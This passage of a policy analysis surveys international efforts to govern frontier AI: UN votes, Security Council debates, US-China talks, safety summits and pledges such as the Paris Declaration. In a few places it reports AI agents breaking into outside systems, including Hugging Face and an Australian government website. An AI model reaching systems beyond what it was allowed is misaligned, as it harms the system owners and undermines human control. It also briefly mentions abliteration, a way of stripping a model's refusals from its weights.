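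Some spending would serve both aims. A laboratory that can identify an unfamiliar virus helps with ordinary disease as well as an attack, and officials who can test an AI model can also judge whether it works in a local language. Rich countries could fund this work and offer supervised access to advanced models in return for support for a capability threshold. They would have to provide the money first, since developing countries have heard many promises of technology and finance at climate talks.

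### The vote of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions and includes all UN members, approved a Russian draft resolution on "supporting the functioning" of the Panel and the Dialogue. 72news.ru reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) reports that Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China were among those in favour.

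The vote was 79 to 57. Reports differ on the number of abstentions, which does not affect the result. Russian outlets give 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47. The higher number is more likely because it brings the total to 183 participating states, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms, whereas 42 would bring it to 178. However, a vote on trade at the same meeting also had 47 abstentions, and a reporter could have confused the two.

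The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. It also opposes letting a small group of countries and corporations monopolise AI and calls for wider access for developing countries, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Much of this resembles earlier texts that passed without a vote.

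The European Union had welcomed resolution 79/325 and the appointment of the Panel, but it opposed a draft meant to support both. EconoTimes reports that Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States, which had also opposed the Panel, complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

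These objections make sense because the Panel and the Dialogue already had their mandates. A further resolution could change little except the emphasis, which its drafters would choose. Governments could oppose it to protect the 2025 wording without opposing either body. Mexico voted in favour but shared some of this concern, calling for respect for the mandates that the Assembly had already given. The choice of sponsors probably mattered too, since European governments that support Ukraine were reluctant to let Russia present itself as the Panel's champion, although none of them gave this as a reason.

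Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay important decisions, particularly on sharing technology and development assistance. He may be partly right about technology, because countries that lead in it are usually reluctant to promise to share it. But his charge does not explain why European governments voted to appoint the Panel only nine months earlier.

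Zambia had a different complaint and abstained because developing countries had no secured funding to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. The lack of funding undermines the claim that a UN forum gives every state an equal voice, since a small country may have a seat in New York but be unable to send anyone who understands capability thresholds.

Some of the division reflects a wider decline of consensus in the committee. It voted on twelve of that session's thirteen texts, including one on sand and dust storms, which the United States opposed because it referred to meetings hosted in Tehran. But only three states voted against that text, compared with 57 against the one on AI. According to the United Nations voting list for 2025, only Argentina and the United States opposed a resolution on information technology for development. However, Russian-led texts on digital matters had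 divided the Assembly before. In December 2019 it adopted one on cybercrime by 79 votes to 60, and Western governments voted against it as a group.

The 79 states in favour were 58% of those voting for or against, but only 41% of the UN's members. They and the 57 states against disagreed about access, authorship and procedure, so the vote does not show which states would support restraining dangerous models. The Assembly has never voted on whether a company may release a model that helps with a pathogen, and states that disagreed in November could agree on that question.

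The Assembly's plenary was due to take the final decision in December, but had apparently not voted by 4 December 2026. The same states sit in both bodies, so the plenary would normally confirm the committee's result. Adoption would not give the Panel or the Dialogue any power over a model's release. Both would still exist if the plenary voted against adoption, because resolution 79/325 created them.

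## The Security Council and the positions of the United States and China

The General Assembly can only recommend measures, however large the majority. The Security Council could oblige all 193 UN members to control AI models, including states that would never sign an AI treaty.

The Council has given orders of this kind before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism, and resolution 1540 later took a similar approach to weapons of mass destruction. A resolution on AI could require each government to stop companies on its territory from releasing models above an agreed capability threshold without safeguards, and to make them protect those models' weights from theft. Governments would write their own laws, and a committee could collect reports on how well those laws worked. In the case of the model that helps with a pathogen,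 the first country's government would then have a legal duty to restrain the company, even if the country had not joined any AI agreement.

The Council would first have to determine that a threat to the peace exists, which is probably the easier part. In 1992 its members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was such a threat. In 2014 the Council said the same of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, although it imposed no binding measures. A model that made an engineered epidemic more likely could fit either precedent.

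The votes would be harder to get. A permanent member can veto even a measure aimed at itself, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on peaceful settlement. The United States and China would seldom need to use the veto, since sponsors tend to drop drafts they expect to fail. Since 2022 the General Assembly has normally debated each veto after it is cast, which makes vetoes more embarrassing, but the Assembly cannot overturn them.

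A Security Council order to all states would also raise a question of fairness. India and other countries complained in 2004 that fifteen states were legislating for the rest. They would have a stronger case over AI, because the United States and China both hold vetoes, are home to most frontier developers, and could shape the rules to suit them.

### Five meetings and no decision

No state can veto a procedural decision, such as what to put on the agenda, so AI has reached the Council fairly easily.

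| Meeting | Subject | Closest approach to a rule on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI and peace in general | Some states wanted a new UN body to govern AI |
| December 2024 | Benefits and risks, especially in war and surveillance | The United States called for "rules of the road" |
| 24 September 2025 | AI and peace, with a long list of threats | The Secretary-General said AI must not make prohibited weapons easier to acquire |
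| 23 September 2026 | Safety of increasingly capable AI | Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI |
| 24 November 2026 | Technology and conflict resolution | The Secretary-General asked for common baselines for frontier AI |

At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that an AI system that can help people understand biology might also help them make biological weapons. This was one of many concerns raised in the Council, and not all the experts who spoke there shared it.

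In December 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told ministers that there was no evidence that current AI added significantly to the threats from search engines and textbooks, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. He asked governments to harmonise their rules so that the rules would not hinder open models. Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, which users had downloaded 650 million times since mid-2023, so his advice also suited his employer. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University told the same meeting that she welcomed the growing recognition that the world needed common safety standards, and proposed a network of research centres to help set them.

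Nine months later Bengio gave the Council a more worrying account. He listed AI help with chemical and biological weapons among the main dangers, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), another unofficial transcript. He added that countries might not trust each other, so they would need better technology for verifying any agreement. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, noted that governments in that debate also discussed disinformation, autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, peacekeeping logistics and Africa's limited internet coverage. It concluded that the Council needed to narrow its focus.

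France brought AI safety before the Security Council in September 2026. The monitoring group Security Council Report described the meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached real outside systems during tests. Bengio acknowledged that many people took the companies' warnings for marketing, but replied that independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition left them no choice but to race. He called for licensing, presumably speaking for himself, since the UN panel he co-chairs is not allowed to recommend policies.

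The meeting was mainly about loss of control over AI. The Council still does not appear to have held a meeting devoted to whether a company may release a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

On 24 November, the day of the divided committee vote in the General Assembly, the Council returned to a broader subject, but Secretary-General António Guterres made his most specific request yet. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted governments to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also wanted credible, independent oversight. Such an agreement would take governments from shared principles to shared thresholds and verification, but Guterres has no vote in the Council.

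None of the five meetings appears to have produced a resolution, or even a formal Council statement, which all fifteen members must agree to. Slovenia made a more modest proposal in 2025, that the Council receive regular briefings on how AI affects peace and security. According to the Stimson Center, Russia argued that Council work on AI would duplicate what other UN bodies were already doing. Russia could veto a resolution even if the United States and China both wanted one.

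### The American position

The United States introduced the General Assembly's first resolution on AI and chaired the December 2024 Council meeting. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said there that his country had a responsibility to influence how AI developed because it was home to the leading companies, and he described efforts to bring other governments into a collective response. By September 2025, under President Trump, the United States was rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI".

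The United States repeated the point in 2026. Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, The Indian Express reported. The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that it should not be "establishing a global regulatory scheme". At a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, a US government-funded broadcaster.

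The administration has several reasons. Trump thinks rules would destroy much of AI's potential, and he wants to keep the American lead over China. He calls AI "almost completely good" but concedes that it has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". Kratsios questions whether international bodies know enough, arguing that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". The government's 2025 AI Action Plan also says that international bodies have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

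Kratsios has a point about expertise, since few governments could judge whether a model's score on a virology test justified restricting it. This is a reason to train officials before writing detailed rules, but not to reject rules permanently. His argument also applies least to his own country, the United States, which already has specialists who can test models.

The American position leaves some room for agreement. Kratsios supports sharing good practice and building national expertise. Several governments could adopt the same test and threshold under their own laws, and announce this together, without giving a UN body any authority. A Council resolution ordering them to adopt the test and threshold would also rely on national laws, but the Trump administration would probably still call it a globalist scheme.

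American officials criticise China mainly for how it uses AI and for what its companies release. Blinken told the Council that repressive governments were using AI to track journalists and dissidents. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous", said that attackers were using them in cyberattacks, and argued that the American lead was the best defence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On that view, slowing American companies would increase the danger.

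### The Chinese position

China wants the UN to have a central role. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN and gives developing countries a larger voice. At the Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He wanted countries to "attach equal importance to development and security", according to The Indian Express.

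Beijing has practical reasons to prefer the UN to the G7 or the OECD, where it has no seat. In the General Assembly it can often count on support from many developing countries, which share its interest in access to technology. China's 2023 initiative opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and one-sided restrictions that disrupt supply chains. American controls on computer chips are the obvious example, though this wording does not name the United States.

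The two governments continued their dispute over chips while they discussed safety. On 16 November 2026, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips to stop Chinese users from renting them abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

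China's criticism is partly justified. The United States opposes global control of AI but controls who may buy the chips, so it keeps the power to regulate for itself. China's own position has a similar weakness, because Beijing traditionally defends state sovereignty at the UN. The "central role" it wants for the UN is therefore probably to host discussion and provide technical help rather than to issue Security Council orders to DeepSeek or Moonshot. China could veto any such orders.

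China does not want to slow development either. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 targets more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In their reported remarks of September and November 2026, Fu and Xi called for safety and human control but not for a pause or a limit on releasing model weights. Giving development and security equal weight also means a safety risk does not automatically justify a delay. Chinese officials would probably see a global limit on computing power as an extension of American chip controls.

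The two governments disagree more about who should make rules than about how fast companies should move. Both accept that AI can be dangerous and want their own industry to keep growing. An agreement on testing before release would fit both positions better than a limit on development, if the tests did not expose either country's secrets.

### What the two have agreed with each other

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The understanding does not provide for inspections, and it required little of either side, since neither is known to have planned to let AI make that decision. It also covers only the use of existing weapons, so it does not address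 the help a model might give someone making a new one.

Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials expected the talks to give Washington useful insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Washington therefore has a good reason to attend, but the prospect of revealing this information also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

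Chinese and US teams discussed AI in September during economic and trade consultations before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The next night the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for serious incidents. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would prompt a warning or what the warning would contain.

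In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Both governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to handle the messages. He thinks an AI agent breaking into systems in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks.

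An attempt to make a pathogen doesn't fit these descriptions well, because nothing visible may happen for months. Suppose an American company finds that a user in a third country has been asking its model how to make a virus spread more easily. No system has failed, and the user may be a vaccine researcher. Governments that waited for proof of harm would warn each other too late, but reporting every suspicious conversation would mean sharing private data about thousands of innocent scientists. The threshold for reporting would have to lie somewhere in between, perhaps at cases where a company had banned an account and told its own government why.

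In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which is the aim closest to safe and secure deployment. Such an exchange would not oblige either government to test a model or to hold back one that failed, but officials who compared methods might find it easier to agree on a threshold later.

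### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed on AI differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions. The next day Trump said he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when anyone would negotiate them.

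Bessent went further in a television interview the same day and said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and later of any "major military operation". A drone's choice of one target would fall under the first phrase but probably not the second.

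Bessent's account may well be accurate, since he was part of the American delegation and leaders often leave sensitive points out of written statements. But the presidents could put a principle in writing when they wanted to. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that they met President Vladimir Putin of Russia on the same day, and that the three then issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Until both governments publish the point on military AI, each can define it as it likes or deny having accepted it.

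It is not clear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue has met. The White House had said the dialogue would next meet in November at the latest, and Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance it. The presidents discussed AI there, but reports of the visit do not describe a separate session of specialists, with named delegates and an agenda. A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi is expected in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

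Biological weapons do not appear in the public descriptions of the dialogue's agenda either. They could come up under testing before release, since developers in both countries list help with weapons among the risks they assess. The subject would also suit the dialogue because both governments have already said in official texts that terrorists might misuse AI for biological weapons.

Experts disagree about how much more to expect. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that current U.S.-China relations allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic aim for now is a conversation about how each side sees the risks. Even that could help if leaders on one side think the danger is much smaller than leaders on the other do.

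### Control by one country

The United States has also shown that it can restrict a model alone, without a treaty or a UN vote. In June 2026, the month Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government stopped foreign governments, companies and individuals from using them, according to MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*. Because both models ran on closed systems, Anthropic, which is subject to American law, could carry out the order by refusing access.

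The main advantage of this approach is speed. A government that discovers a dangerous ability in a model could restrict that model within a week, whereas the parties to a treaty would first have to arrange a meeting. The June order also shows that, at least for closed models, one government can already do what a global agreement would require of it.

However, the order was badly targeted as protection against weapons, because it restricted access by users' nationality rather than by what they were doing. A vaccine researcher in Paris lost access just as a terrorist there would. Restricting Fable 5 cannot have added much protection against pathogens, because Anthropic had already blocked almost all biology questions on that model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so restricting it may have achieved more, but checks on each customer would have been more precise.

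The order also affected allies, and the European Union responded by calling for cooperation on frontier AI. Its officials had reason to worry, since a government that cannot use a model cannot test it properly or prepare its hospitals and laboratories for what it can do. Foreign users also had a new reason to choose open-weight Chinese models, which nobody can switch off. If many did, the order would have moved some use from a system that a company monitors to unmonitored models.

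Chip controls work more slowly, by making it harder for a rival to train a frontier model at all. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Trump sees a limit to this approach. KJZZ reported that he told reporters on 20 November, "China makes chips too," and added that Chinese companies would supply themselves if Americans would not. He also announced penalties for American companies that build data centres abroad. If he imposed them, even more of the world's computing power would be in the United States, and developing countries would have more reason to share China's complaint about monopoly.

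China can retaliate with its own controls. In November its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new chip rules, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. These minerals are used in electronics and many other industries. If each side keeps tightening controls, trade disputes may take up the meetings in which officials are meant to warn each other about dangerous models, as happened with the consultations in September.

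### Two governments or all of them

A deal between the United States and China could lead to a universal one. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the disarmament committee in Geneva. Other governments secured changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, and the General Assembly endorsed the result the following June, though China and France stayed outside the treaty until 1992. The two countries did much the same with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1971. Their joint draft on radiological weapons in 1979 failed, so agreement between the leading powers helps but does not guarantee success.

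The same sequence could suit AI. The United States and China could first agree on a test and a threshold for models that help with pathogens, since their companies build most of these models. Other countries could then negotiate over access and over who judges the test results. They would probably ask for something in return, as the non-nuclear states did, and Washington and Beijing might have to offer supervised use of their best models.

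A bilateral deal could also leave other countries worse off. The two governments might set a threshold just above the models their own companies wanted to sell, then consider the matter settled and ignore UN proposals. A deal that depends on two presidents is also fragile. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem while they were both in charge, The Straits Times reported, but Trump had only about two years left in office.

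A warning channel between only the United States and China would leave out other countries that need warnings. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026, Australia was the country that most needed to know. The United States could have told Australia directly because the two are allies, but a poor country without such ties might learn of a similar intrusion, or of a suspected pathogen project on its territory, only from the news.

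If the United States and China wanted to extend a common rule to every country, they could take it to the Security Council. Even with all five permanent members in favour, the resolution would need votes from at least four of the ten elected members, who could ask in return that more countries be given a right to warnings. The two governments could also provide this without a resolution, by agreeing to pass on any alert to the countries it concerns. Nothing they have announced so far appears to require them to share alerts in this way.

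## Pledges by groups of governments and companies

Governments can make pledges on AI safety without waiting for the United States and China. A small group can choose its own members, write a stronger text than all 193 UN member states would accept, and ask companies to sign it as well. But its pledges will do little about a dangerous model from a country outside the group unless that country later adopts them.

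### Four summits

The AI summits, which Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted in turn, are the longest trial of this approach.

| Summit | Who signed | Who refused or stayed out | What they promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | None of the governments present | To identify the risks of frontier models together | National testing institutes and an international scientific report |
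| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders), 27 and the EU (ministers) | China | A network of institutes and proposals for thresholds; companies promised safety frameworks | The network and several frameworks, but no joint thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | A foundation for public-interest AI, but no safety rules |
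| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Neither leading AI power | Wider access and voluntary sharing of tools | No joint rule on frontier models so far |

The Bletchley signatories warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to the UK government, they agreed that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or control problems. The declaration, which IT-Online reproduced, gives developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring those systems' safety, including through testing.

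China's signature mattered because relations with the United States were poor. Washington had tightened its chip controls about two weeks earlier. Yet Gina Raimondo, whose Commerce Department ran those controls, sat on stage beside China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Global adversaries and allies reach first agreement on containing AI risks*. Wu called AI governance "a common task faced by humanity". Courthouse News reported that he also wanted AI that people could review, monitor and trace, and said every country, whatever its size, had a right to use it. Both governments had now signed the same description of the danger, which either could later cite to the other.

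Some delegates disliked China's presence at Bletchley, and the agreement with Beijing was narrow. The United States and China shared a principle, but only the United States and its partners discussed how to test for the danger. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain and the United States had also just announced their own testing institutes, according to Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit*.

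The next texts were harder for China to sign. In the Seoul Declaration, published by the UK government, leaders wanted AI to "protect and promote democratic values", which China, as a one-party state, could hardly endorse. But the Chinese company Zhipu AI was one of sixteen developers that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

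Safety was no longer the main subject in Paris, where France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs and access. Stuart Russell complained that the draft statement lacked explicit commitments on cyber defence, biotechnology and disinformation, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Nedbalost, země by to neměly podepsat*. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thought its wording would antagonise both the American and the British governments. Neither government signed the statement. Britain wanted more on national security, while the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. A French official played down their refusal, telling *Politico* that big diplomatic declarations don't matter.

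In New Delhi, the United States rejoined other governments in endorsing a voluntary text about spreading the benefits of AI. Companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. The promises are useful, but a company could keep all of them and still publish a model that helps with weapons.

Across the four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled as the commitments on dangerous models weakened. This is partly because the later summits included many more countries whose first concern is access to AI, and partly because the US government changed in January 2025. The summits do not prove that a large group can never agree on safety, since the hosts also chose different subjects. But a host who measures success by the number of signatures has a reason to drop whatever is most likely to deter signatories.

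### The network of testing institutes

The most practical result of the Seoul summit was an agreement to connect national AI safety institutes. The UK government announced that the institutes would share information about models' "limitations, capabilities and risks" and monitor incidents. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China does not appear to have joined since, although a group of Chinese institutions formed a counterpart to the foreign institutes in 2025.

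The members have tested models together at least three times. In the first exercise, in 2024, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, covering general knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Early in 2025, members tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages and found them somewhat weaker outside English. Later that year they tested agents for several risks, including leaking sensitive information and assisting fraud.

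None of these exercises measured whether models could help someone make pathogens or chemical weapons. Institutes from countries as different as Kenya and Japan can more easily share test questions about fraud than about making a virus. Britain and the United States tested models' biological abilities together in late 2024, before or around the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the two countries have shared secrets for decades. The network's finding still matters for weapons, since small differences in testing method could affect whether a model is found to cross a threshold.

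In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sometimes shortened to NAAIMES. They dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The new name may have helped to keep the United States involved, since the Trump administration dislikes talk of AI safety but is willing to develop measurements and standards. If so, the change was a small concession to keep the country with the most frontier developers.

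Countries can also cooperate with one of the institutes directly. On 12 November 2026, Britain and Norway announced that the AI Security Institute and its counterpart AI Norway would "explore" sharing good practice on testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. This commits them only to exploring the work, but such an arrangement could give officials in Norway, which was not a founding member of the network, some of the same expertise.

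### The Call for Control

By September 2026, AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems, and safety was again a subject for heads of government. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

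- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

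The official page of the call to keep artificial intelligence under human control carries 22 signatures from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Press reports often count 22 states, including DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. The countries include Western democracies such as Germany, Canada and Australia, as well as Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China are not on the list. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

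The first request is less demanding than the word "mandatory" suggests, because it is addressed to companies, and only governments can make a test mandatory for a company's competitors. The second request asks governments for common standards rather than laws. The text does not mention biological or chemical weapons or say what should happen to a model that fails. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds.

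This vagueness probably helped 20 countries agree quickly. The promise not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits would have appealed to Kenya and South Africa, and the reference to thresholds gives security officials something to develop. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, a signatory, wanted to "find practical ways to build common ground and bring more countries along", according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

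In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to seeking a global agreement because it would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. He is right that governments can enforce those laws without waiting for diplomacy, and nothing in the Call prevents them from doing so. But a European fine has little effect on a developer with no business in Europe, even if Europeans can download its model.

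On 28 October, leaders from 31 countries took part in an online meeting to follow up on the initiative's launch, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Taking part did not make a country a signatory, but Romania, which was not on the September list, sent its foreign minister and offered to contribute to groups on particular themes.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, for a meeting on AI safety. Safety had almost disappeared from the text of the summit he hosted less than two years earlier. The French presidency published the result of the November meeting as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government published it as a declaration.

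The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Many early reports counted six governments and ten companies, which matches a Canadian list described in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). That list lacked Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but included the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society groups. The declaration remains open for signature, so the numbers may change again.

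According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. No Chinese company is on either list, although Zhipu AI had joined the pledge in Seoul. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussion. The declaration therefore covers two of the leading American developers but lacks their government's support.

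The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to misuse "in the cyber and CBRN domains" and to loss of control. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. This could help smaller countries, which now have to compare companies' reports that use different tests and terms. It would help least with weapons risks, because evaluators would keep the most useful results secret.

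Governments and companies also commit to sharing information and early warnings, but for serious incidents they only "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Their list of things to report includes "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could cover a user whom a company has banned for suspicious work on a virus. Reporting such cases would fill a gap in the channel between the United States and China, which so far seems better suited to visible accidents. Governments also promise whistleblowers a safe way to report systemic risks.

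Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already allows outside tests may not have to change anything. They make a firmer promise to install shutdown mechanisms, including during training and internal use, which many rules on deployment don't cover.

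Open weights are the main weakness, because the shutdown promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which excludes downloaded copies. Developers also "acknowledge the risk" from people removing safeguards, including by abliteration, a technique that edits a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests, but they add that open-weight development has benefits worth preserving. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish weights, and Hugging Face distributes other developers' models, so they would probably not have signed a text that restricted open weights. A signatory about to publish the weights of a model that gives real help with a pathogen would have to disclose the risk and perhaps admit outside testers, but nothing in the text would clearly stop the release.

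Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025, thinks the Paris Call is too weak. The signatories set no shared limits on risk. The Élysée's announcement also gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who studies technology law at the University of Ottawa, says he has "nothing against anything in the statement" but expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up. He adds that voluntary standards have not worked before.

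The French presidency says the declaration brings together companies' commitments to an international response for the first time, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). That exaggerates its novelty, since sixteen companies had already made international commitments in Seoul, and the declaration mentions them. However, governments and companies rarely accept duties in the same document. In an interview mostly about protecting children, Macron spoke of creating the start of frontier AI regulation, promoting European rules and pushing "the Americans, the Canadians, and the others" to do the same, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026).

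CeSIA's criticism is correct about the text. Whether Macron's defence is right depends on what happens next, and a fair early test would be whether the repository exists by late 2027 and contains results that a company would have preferred not to publish.

### How a small agreement can widen

Governments can influence foreign companies most quickly by setting conditions on access to their market. The EU's AI Act applies to models that a company offers in the EU, wherever the company is based. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, although all four are American and the US government dislikes such rules. Meta refused, and no large Chinese developer appears to have signed. This pressure works best on companies that earn money from European customers, and less well on a company that gives its model weights away, because it loses little by ignoring Europe.

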